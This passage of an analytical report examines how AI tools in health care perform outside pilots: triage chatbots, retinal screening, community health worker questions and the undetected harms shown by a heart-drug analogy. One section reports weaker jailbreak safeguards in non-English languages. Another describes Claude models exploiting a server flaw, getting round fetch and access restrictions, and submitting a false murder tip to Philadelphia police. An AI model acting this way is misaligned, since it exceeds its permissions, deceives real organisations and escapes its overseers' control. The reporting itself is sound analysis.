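| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right level of care about as often as people using the chatbots, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of them, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

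Users were also poor at telling which of the models' suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were right. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed much of the problem.

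The study took place in 2024, and all three models are now out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge but still often fail to request the information they need. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on advising patients how urgently to seek care. Even with extra instructions, the models identified on average 33.5% of cases where they needed more information, compared with 75.8% of cases that needed urgent care. The best models may do better. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the severity of medical emergencies more than half the time.

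In a clinic, staff take the patient's history, which supplies much of the information Bean's participants left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one eventually accepted. A nurse with modest training could probably give an AI much better information than most patients would, even if she couldn't judge its answer.

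### The case that weaker sites gain more

Less expert users miss more of the AI's errors, but they also make more errors of their own that a good system could prevent. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might bring more benefit in poorer settings, and cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant who, she says, would otherwise have gone home.

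The argument holds even if weaker users can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose a user who disagrees with the AI is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Then:

gain in accuracy = share of disagreements in which the user follows the AI × (the AI's accuracy − the user's own accuracy)

If the AI is right 90% of the time and users follow it in 60% of disagreements, a user who is right 80% of the time gains 6 percentage points in accuracy, while one who is right 50% of the time gains 24. Experts can gain more than this by rejecting bad advice, but an expert who is right 80% of the time can't gain more than 20.

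Experts may also reject good advice too often. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that around 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained people such as doctors.

This argument is strong, but it depends on the AI being as accurate with this user's inputs as it was in testing, the AI giving one clear answer, and the user being able to act on that answer. The formula also counts all errors as equally bad, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee greater net safety.

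### Students who gained and business owners who lost

Some experiments support the argument. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one did so 32.4% of the time. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got the right answer and none of the others did.

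*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found that, among 185 medical students, those who did worst without AI gained most from it. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, since students who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better on a second attempt anyway. The AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did, so the students apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped or harmed them.

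A trial of business advice had the opposite result for weaker performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned which of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs would get an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant had no clear effect on average revenues and profits. But in a later version of the paper, Otis and colleagues report that entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

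The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and carried out. A newer model than GPT-4 would not necessarily close the gap, because the gap arises after the advice is given. The results come from subgroups, so they are less certain than the overall finding. Poor judgement may not be the whole explanation either, since struggling businesses may have had less money to carry out the better ideas.

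| Users | Task | Result for less expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*) | Name the diagnosis in a written case | Large gain |
| Medical students (*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*) | Rank possible diagnoses | Weakest students gained most |
| The public (Bean and colleagues) | Describe symptoms and choose among suggestions | No gain in choosing care, worse at naming conditions |
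| Entrepreneurs (Otis and colleagues) | Choose business advice and carry it out | Weaker performers lost |

The result seems to depend on how much judgement the tool leaves to the user. Weaker users tend to benefit when the question has one right answer and they know enough to describe the case, as medical students do. They benefit less, or do worse, when they have to decide what to tell the AI and which of its suggestions to follow. This explanation comes from comparing a few studies with very different users and tasks. A direct test would randomly assign both strong and weak users to receive either a single recommendation or a list of options from the same model.

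AI Consult falls between these extremes. It reads the notes automatically and suggests one action, which should help less expert clinicians. But they still have to enter the right details and decide whether a red alert is correct. Even at Penda, some of the first version's harmful advice reached clinicians' final notes.

### Whether better models reduce the need for review

Doctors seem to be getting more out of AI than they used to. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when doctors had access to GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

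A more accurate model also leaves fewer errors to catch. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Pathologists adopted its error and lost accuracy as a result in 12 of those 120 observations, or 0.2% of the total. Even if they had accepted every wrong prediction, the AI could have misled them in at most 2.3% of observations.

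But the pathologists' expertise still matters. They accepted a tenth of the AI's errors. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists got roughly 80% of cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. If less expert readers accepted 80% of the AI's errors, it would mislead them in 1.8% of cases, and the model would have to make an eighth as many errors to bring the risk back to the pathologists' level.

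Users may also check a better model less carefully. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute over-reliance on machines to how people divide limited attention. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct answers has little reason to study the next one. None of these experiments compared how well people catch errors when a tool is often wrong and when it is rarely wrong, so it is unclear how much of a better model's advantage less careful checking would cancel out.

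When a model is more accurate than its users, their review can also do harm. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Less expert reviewers would probably overrule more correct answers and miss more wrong ones. A clinic with one experienced doctor and several less trained staff might therefore do better to have the doctor review the cases where an error would be most dangerous, such as prescriptions for infants, than to ask everyone to check everything.

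## Data quality, equipment, connectivity and language

The same model can make more errors at a new site if more of its inputs there are poor. Suppose a model gives hazardous advice for 2% of clear inputs and 20% of poor ones. If 5% of a pilot's inputs are poor, 2.9% of the model's outputs will be hazardous. At a site where 40% of inputs are poor, 9.2% of outputs will be hazardous. If the pilot's organisers discard poor inputs before testing, they will measure a rate of only 2%.

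Inputs can get worse when a photograph is too dark, a record omits the allergy that makes a drug dangerous, or users write in a language the model handles badly or in local shorthand such as Penda's "FGC". Advice that is sound in general can be useless at a site that lacks the recommended test or drug, if the model's input doesn't include that fact. Advice can also arrive too late, as Penda found after launch, or not at all.

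### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness without early treatment. Google developed an AI system that looks for it in photographs of the back of the eye. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the early results. On American photographs in 2016, at the more cautious of two settings, the system detected 97.5% of cases that needed referral (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% of the rest (its specificity). On existing Thai photographs in 2019, the figures were 96.9% and 95.6%.

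Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and results could take ten weeks. The AI was supposed to provide them in ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. The system also had to upload each image to the cloud, and one nurse said patients had been waiting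 since 6 a.m. but the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

Accuracy figures for graded images exclude the photographs that the system rejects. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. If the system had rejected photographs from a fifth of those patients, it would have created about 540,000 referrals a year, or 2,700 for every retinal specialist. General eye doctors could have seen many of the referred patients.

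During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' medical records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This helped patients but used more specialist time, which Thailand already lacked.

A study of the system's accuracy ran alongside the fieldwork, and its results came out two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022). The study followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and compared the AI with the regional retina specialists who checked every image.

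| Detecting sight-threatening disease | AI | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The AI's accuracy largely held up in ordinary clinics, where it found more of the dangerous cases than the specialists did, with about as many false alarms. However, not every patient got the quick answer that was promised. The two studies are compatible because they measured different things.

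The specialists' check was a safety measure that a clinic without specialists could not copy. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), two ophthalmologists warned that patients might have nowhere to go for treatment after a positive result. They also noted a lack of evidence that instant results made patients more likely to attend referrals. A Rwandan trial has since found some evidence that they do. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, 51.5% of patients attended after an instant AI result, compared with 39.6% after delayed human grading.

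### What later deployments found

By March 2026, Google's system had performed over a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026). Brant and colleagues, many of them from Google, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients screened at 45 Indian sites between 2019 and 2023. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. Image quality was still a problem, and the AI rejected 20.9% of photographs, about the same share as in Thailand. For patients over 60, it rejected 32.5%. Staff may have retaken some of the rejected photographs.

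The study reports that the system missed none of the 146 severe cases, meaning it would have referred all of them. But the published sensitivity implies that the AI had rejected the photographs in roughly a dozen of these cases. The programme caught them only because it refers everyone whose photograph the AI can't grade. A clinic that used the same software but sent those patients home would miss about 8% of its severe cases, even though the AI would be just as accurate on the images it graded.

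A system can also fail by grading images that are too poor to read. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested three commercial systems in northern India using a low-cost camera and found specificity ranging from 14% to 96%. They installed the best system at a community health centre in Punjab, where human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable. The AI graded 46 of those 50. Many of the unreadable eyes had cataracts, and their AI results would have looked as trustworthy as any others.

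The paper's abstract gives the AI's sensitivity for any retinopathy at the health centre as 99.6%. That can't be right, because the AI found disease in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189. The paper's figures for sensitivity and specificity appear to be swapped, which would put the true sensitivity at about 65%. Sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer was 79%.

The photographer's skill also mattered. Agreement between the AI and the human graders on image quality was no better than chance in February but substantial by June (kappa 0.74). Duggal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the optometrist taking better photographs. A pilot that started measuring in June would have missed the period when the photographs were worst, and staff at each new site have to go through the same learning period.

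Developers partly decide how often a system rejects images. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, one product could not analyse the images of 25.5% of 1,716 patients. Another scored every patient with a photograph, though it recommended excluding some eyes from 120 of them. Published accuracy figures often don't show how many images were rejected. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of research in low- and middle-income countries in which about 31 studies left ungradable images out of their results.

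### Questions from community health workers

Language models have a similar problem with unclear questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 Rwandan community health workers to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Experts then rated answers to about 500 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, such as accuracy and understanding of the local context.

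The best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5. Gemini-2 beat local general practitioners by 0.83 points, although the raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers. Most test questions had been translated into English. The models scored only 0.15 points lower on average on 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, except for Meditron-70B, an older medical model whose Kinyarwanda answers were unusable. General-purpose models seem to have closed much of the language gap for medical questions like these, and the models tested are already out of date.

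But the questions were unusually clean. The health workers had a day's training in describing cases and were told to record somewhere quiet. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings (21%) because they were inaudible, incomplete or lacked information a clinician would need. Linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. A live service would receive the bad recordings too, and no nurse would remove them. Better models may not solve this, since even recent ones often don't prompt users for missing information. An average score can also hide a few dangerous answers.

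In a smaller study, 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Nigeria answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the answers written with ChatGPT's help as more accurate and complete, according to *Evaluating frontline health workers responses to patient inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues). Neither study tested whether patients fared better.

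### Safeguards in other languages

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training can work less well in languages with little text to learn from, or when a prompt mixes languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which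 are attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards.

On average, human reviewers found 14.9% of one model's answers unacceptable and 26.3% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, with acceptability staying within about 10–15% of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave an unacceptable answer about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have far more text online than Kiswahili, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain these failures. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

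In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Some Kiswahili answers repeated the question, switched to English or answered a different question. Others began with a refusal or a warning but then gave part of the harmful information.

The automated grader, another language model that the institutes were testing as a cheaper substitute for human reviewers, often misjudged answers of that last kind. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A small deployer with no Telugu-speaking reviewer might rely on such a grader and conclude that its system is safer than it is.

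These results come from single test runs with few reviewers, and both models date from 2024. Many of the prompts also test deliberate misuse, which is a different risk from a nurse getting a garbled answer about a fever. Some evidence suggests the problem has persisted. Welo Data, which sells language data and so has a commercial interest in the finding, tested 79 languages and found that prompting in a low-resource language could make a harmful response four to five times as likely, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*. That ratio means little without the English rate, since five times 0.1% is only 0.5%. On present evidence, newer models have narrowed the language gap more clearly for medical answers than for safeguards.

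### Engineering the faults away

Many of these faults look fixable. Software can run on the device instead of in the cloud, and it can refuse to answer when its inputs are poor. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a test of an offline eye-screening system in an outpatient clinic in Liberia, although it assessed accuracy only on gradable cases and few of the patients had the disease. Offline operation removes the upload delay, but the developer can't see errors or send repairs until somebody connects the device.

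Improving input data usually takes people and equipment as well as software. At the Punjab health centre, staff sealed the windows to make a dark room so that patients' pupils would widen before the photograph. The optometrist had 15 days of training. The team also made some clinical details mandatory in the software. This prevents blank fields, but hurried users may enter guesses, which are harder to detect.

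Remote reviewers can grade some of the images the AI rejects. In the Indian sample, the AI rejected 947 photographs, while ophthalmologists found only 596 ungradable, so they could read at least 351 (37%) of those the AI had rejected. Google could also make the system's threshold less strict, but then it would grade more images that it might get wrong.

### When the system refuses and no specialist is available

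Rejecting an unclear photograph is safe only if someone then examines the patient. In Punjab, the programme referred 64 people. The researchers reached 28 of them by phone a month later, and only nine had acted on the referral. Five of those nine had gone to facilities with no eye care. Eleven people said they hadn't gone because it was harvest season. These patients had been told they had signs of disease, and people who hear only that their photograph was unclear may be even less likely to go.

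Suppose a system can't read the photographs of 200 patients, 20 of whom have serious eye disease. It could refuse to grade them, and the clinic would refer all 200. Or it could make rough guesses, flagging 12 of the 20 patients with disease and 36 of the 180 without it, and the clinic would refer those 48.

| Cases a specialist finds (invented figures) | Appointments for everyone referred | Only 20 appointments |
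|---|---|---|
| AI refuses, clinic refers all 200 | 20 | 2 |
| AI guesses, clinic refers the 48 it flags | 12 | 5 |

Refusing is much better if every patient can see a specialist. With only 20 appointments, given out at random among those referred, the rough guess finds more than twice as many cases because it refers fewer healthy people. A strict threshold could therefore be reasonable for a pilot next to an eye hospital but cause patients at a remote clinic to lose their sight.

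However, the guess wrongly reassures eight people with serious disease, and they may not come back when their sight gets worse. The guess also has to be better than chance, which is doubtful when a cataract clouds the eye. A remote clinic might do better to have the system report that the image is poor and rank patients by apparent risk, without clearing any of them. The clinic could then give its few appointments to those ranked highest and ask the others to return for another photograph.

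## Whether harm is noticed and acted on

If an AI system wrongly clears a patient's eye photograph and she loses her sight two years later, the clinic that screened her may never hear about it. She may go to a hospital in another town, where nobody knows an AI graded her photograph. The clinic's records will then show no harm from the system.

How far a site's records understate harm depends on its detection rate:

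reported harm rate = true harm rate × detection rate

A weaker site can therefore look safer than the pilot:

| Invented figures | Pilot | Weaker site |
|---|---|---|
| True harms per 1,000 uses | 4 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Reported harms per 1,000 uses | 3.2 | 2 |

The weaker site has two and a half times as many harms, but its reported rate is more than a third lower. A health ministry that compared only the reports would conclude that the system had become safer as it spread.

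Better monitoring can also make a site look worse. Suppose the weaker site starts phoning patients after their visits, which raises its detection rate from 20% to 60%. It learns enough from the calls to halve its true harm rate to 5 per 1,000, but its reported rate still rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000. If the ministry ranks sites by reported harms, this site could improve its ranking by stopping the calls.

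A low detection rate also means that more people are harmed before anyone reacts. If each site switches the system off after its third recorded harm, about four people will have been harmed by then at the pilot and 15 at the weaker site.

### Why harms go unrecorded

A harm is recorded only if somebody learns that it happened, suspects that the AI contributed and reports it. Pilots often have extra staff for this. In the randomised trial at Penda, research assistants phoned patients twice, whereas an ordinary clinic mostly hears from patients who come back.

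Nobody can trace a harm to the AI without a record of its advice. A doctor looking into a missed diagnosis needs to know whether the tool's output supported the correct diagnosis, advised against it or left it out. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that systems able to take actions record the evidence for each action, the system's uncertainty and the rule that permitted the action.

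A perspective article argues that the most serious AI failures are often quiet. The errors look like normal work, build up over time and weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise have caught them. Users who get a long run of good answers come to rely on the system too much, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The article does not estimate how common such failures are. As an illustration, if a tool made one severe error in 10,000 uses, a clinician who used it 15 times a day would encounter one every two or three years.

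A site can estimate its detection rate by also checking for harms another way. Suppose it phones a random sample of patients and finds 20 harms, four of which staff had already reported. Staff are then reporting about 20% of harms, so 12 reports in a year would imply about 60 harms. The true number is probably higher, because the calls miss patients who have died or moved away, and a patient with a missed eye disease may still feel fine.

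### What a clean record can rule out

Even with perfect detection, a site may record no harm because it has been lucky. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to put a limit on this. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so:

95% upper limit on the harm rate, after no harms in n cases ≈ 3/n

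If no harm is found in 100 cases, the true harm rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none is found in 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%.

For the 99 clean replies in Penda's first audit, the limit is about 3%. Agweyu and colleagues later found a rate of 7.8%, and luck can't plausibly explain the difference. By the same formula, if the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of 99 clean replies in a row would be 0.922⁹⁹, or about 0.03%. At 6.5%, the low end of their 95% interval, it would be about 0.1%.

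The rule of three allows for chance but not for harms that nobody noticed. Including the detection rate gives a higher limit:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (n × detection rate)

In the 2025 rollout study, Korom and colleagues found no staff reports that the tool's advice had actively caused harm in about 20,900 visits. If staff had noticed and reported every harm, the upper limit would be 1.4 harms per 10,000 visits, or three patients in the whole study. If they had reported only one harm in 20, the limit would be 60 patients. Nobody measured what share of harms staff noticed and reported.

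A small site needs a long time to gather useful evidence of this kind. To rule out a harm rate above 1 per 1,000, it needs 3,000 cases with no detected harm if it detects every harm, and 15,000 if it detects a fifth of them. A clinic that sees 30 patients a day would need 100 days to reach the first number and 500 to reach the second. The cases also have to resemble later ones, so 3,000 consultations without harm in the dry season are weak evidence about how a tool will perform in malaria season.

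### A heart drug that needed blood tests

Spironolactone, a cheap drug for heart failure, can cause high blood potassium (hyperkalaemia), which can stop the heart if severe. The risk is greater for patients who also take ACE inhibitors, another standard treatment for heart failure. Patients may have no warning symptoms, so doctors rely on blood tests to catch the problem early.

In 1999, the RALES trial found that spironolactone cut the risk of death in severe heart failure by 30%. The investigators checked patients' potassium closely and excluded people whose potassium was already high or whose kidneys worked poorly. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, an article on treating heart failure, reports that severe hyperkalaemia occurred in 14 patients on spironolactone (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few cases, the trial could not rule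 out that the drug tripled the risk.

Doctors began prescribing spironolactone much more widely as soon as the results of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study came out. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario. The table covers those who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

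| Ontario, per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

In 2001, Ontario had about 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia than expected from the earlier trend (95% interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120). Overall deaths and readmissions for heart failure did not fall significantly, although RALES had led doctors to expect a benefit.

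Few doctors could have noticed this pattern. The 73 extra deaths in a year were spread across a whole province, so most doctors would have seen only one frail patient die. Researchers published the pattern five years after the trial. They found it only by linking two large sets of records, so a country without linked records might never have found it.

Juurlink and colleagues concluded that closer laboratory monitoring and more careful prescribing might reduce the harm. Some evidence suggests that doctors outside the trial fell short on both. HCPLive (2006) describes research in which only two-thirds of patients on the drug had their potassium and kidney function tested. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which prescribing rose sevenfold after RALES, and 31% of cases were outside the trial's limits for potassium or kidney function.

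### The Scottish study that found no rise

Researchers in Tayside, a region of Scotland, suspected that doctors there managed spironolactone better. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) used linked records covering about 400,000 people. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 patients in early 1999 to 70.1 in late 2001. Admissions for hyperkalaemia did not increase. The whole region had three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001.

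Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Between early 1999 and late 2001, the number of people in Tayside taking spironolactone doubled from 1,018 to 2,067, and the number of potassium tests they had doubled from 5,246 to 10,534. Patients therefore averaged about five tests every six months in both periods.

The doctors also acted on the results. Of 578 patients whose potassium rose above 6 mmol/l between 1995 and 2001, 78% later stopped taking the drug and another 6% took a lower dose. Mild hyperkalaemia became more common over the study period but severe hyperkalaemia did not, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that doctors caught the problem early. A count of all abnormal results would have made the drug seem increasingly dangerous.

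A detailed critique in the online replies to *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* disputes this explanation. It points out that the Ontario patients were all over 65 while the Scottish study also included younger people, that Wei and colleagues took little account of other differences between patients, and that their six-month intervals could have hidden a real change. These objections are fair. The critique also suggests that the extra blood tests may have reflected payments to family doctors for testing, but those payments began in April 2004, so they can't explain the results up to 2001.

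The patients' health probably mattered as well as the monitoring. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* notes that RALES patients were younger than those in an observational study (65 compared with 78). In Tayside, 76% of the heart failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia had an earlier kidney test result that would have excluded them from RALES. Older patients with weak kidneys are more likely to develop hyperkalaemia, and they have more to gain from regular tests.

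The two studies can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of age and kidney function, since neither assigned patients to more or fewer tests. But they show that rapid uptake of the same drug can have very different results. The low rate of harm in RALES was measured in patients whom the investigators had selected and then monitored. An AI pilot that phones every patient the next day has a similar limitation. If the calls catch deteriorating patients in time, they reduce harm as well as measure it, and a site that copies the tool without the calls should expect more harm and fewer reports of it.

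### False alarms and misleading comparisons

Monitoring can also produce false alarms. In another reply to the Scottish study, a junior doctor describes patients sent to hospital in the evening because of a high potassium result. Some of the blood samples had deteriorated on the way to the laboratory, and repeat tests were normal. The detection formula counts every recorded harm as real, so a site with many false alarms could report more harm than it has. Each false alarm also takes up staff time, which is scarce at the sites that most need better detection.

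Comparisons based on routine records can mislead too. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce the RALES trial by matching patients who took spironolactone with similar patients who did not. One-year survival among those taking the drug was just over 80%, much as in the trial. But when they were compared with the matched patients, the drug appeared to raise the risk of death substantially, probably because doctors had given it to patients who were sicker in ways the records didn't capture.

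A deployer that compares cases with and without AI advice could make the same mistake. Clinicians had to press a button to consult the first version of Penda's tool, and they may well have done so more often for difficult patients. If so, patients whose clinicians consulted the tool could have had worse outcomes than other patients even if the advice was harmless. If clinicians instead used the tool mainly for easy cases, the advice could have done some harm even if both groups had equally good outcomes.

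### Which hospitals check their own AI

Testing a model on a site's own patients can reveal some problems before anyone is harmed. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy using their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

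Even in one of the world's richest health systems, roughly four in ten hospitals using these models had not reported checking whether the models were accurate for their own patients. Hospitals were more likely to check if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed models themselves. Most hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their electronic records, so a small independent hospital could be running the same model as a large one without the same means of checking whether it works.

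The survey is from 2023 and mainly concerns older kinds of predictive model, so the shares may have changed. Hospitals also reported on their own practices, and a single check before launch would count as an evaluation. Language models are harder to check in some ways. A hospital can compare a predicted risk with what happened to the patient, but a clinician has to read a language model's advice and judge whether it was sound.

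Good documentation would help a small deployer decide what to look for. Some developers publish model cards or system cards, which describe what a system is for and where it performs badly. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption of these documents is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Even a complete list of known weaknesses would leave out faults that arise from a site's own records, equipment or staff.

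### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Organisations with far more expertise than any hospital also miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from tests and internal work in which the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The models also used link-shortening services to get past limits on their web-fetching tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

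One of those forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall someone matching the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to sign in to websites, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

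*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and 72 of them passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Faster reporting would have saved nine days at most, so the main failure was in detection.

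The police had not noticed the false tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic called. The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, which also meant that Anthropic got no warning that its test was sending false information to real organisations. A department without spam filtering might have wasted detectives' time on the tip, but it might also have discovered the problem sooner. Officials did not explain to ABC News why the tip went to spam, so it is hard to know whether the next one would have gone there too.

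Anthropic describes the impact of the cases it has identified so far as minimal. That may be right, but we can't tell from these incidents how many others it missed. They also happened during the developer's own testing rather than at a clinic or office using a finished product. They are good evidence that skilled staff don't guarantee quick detection, but we can't infer from them how often harm goes unnoticed elsewhere.

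Anthropic found the problem in a later review, then shut down the test, added a validation step, turned off internet access for Claude in its internal tests and began changing how it trains the model. By contrast, a clinic using an AI tool has to notice the problem first, and then can rarely do more than switch the tool off or ask the vendor to fix it. At the invented weaker site's rate of 10 harms per 1,000 uses, a clinic with 30 uses a day would have about 22 harms in 72 days.

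### Reports that never reach anyone else

When one site finds a harm, other sites using the same system need to know. Public databases of AI incidents are meant to help, but they rely heavily on news stories and voluntary submissions. Nobody knows what share of AI harms these databases miss, because working that out would require a separate, more complete count.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports with a fuller search for cases. In the median study, 94% of adverse reactions had gone unreported. Reporting of AI harms could easily be worse, because drug reporting systems have existed for decades and doctors usually know which drugs a patient has taken, while patients and even staff may not know that an AI was involved. There is no direct evidence of how many AI harms go unreported.

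Harms that reach a database are unlikely to be typical. A newspaper in Singapore covered the false tip in Philadelphia within a day of Anthropic's report, although the tip never reached an investigator. A wrong dose at a rural clinic would probably not make the local news. If most entries come from well-known companies and large public bodies, that may only be because journalists pay attention to them.

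A deployer that searches a database for its own tool and finds nothing has therefore learned little. If people report 6% of harms, as in the median drug study, the tool could have caused up to about 50 harms without any appearing in the database, however many times people have used it.

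## What staged AI releases reveal about later users

In a staged release, a developer gives successively larger groups access to an AI system and decides between stages whether to continue. This can protect deployers with less capacity, because problems may appear among early users before later ones join. The protection depends on how closely the early users resemble the later ones.

### How a staged release works

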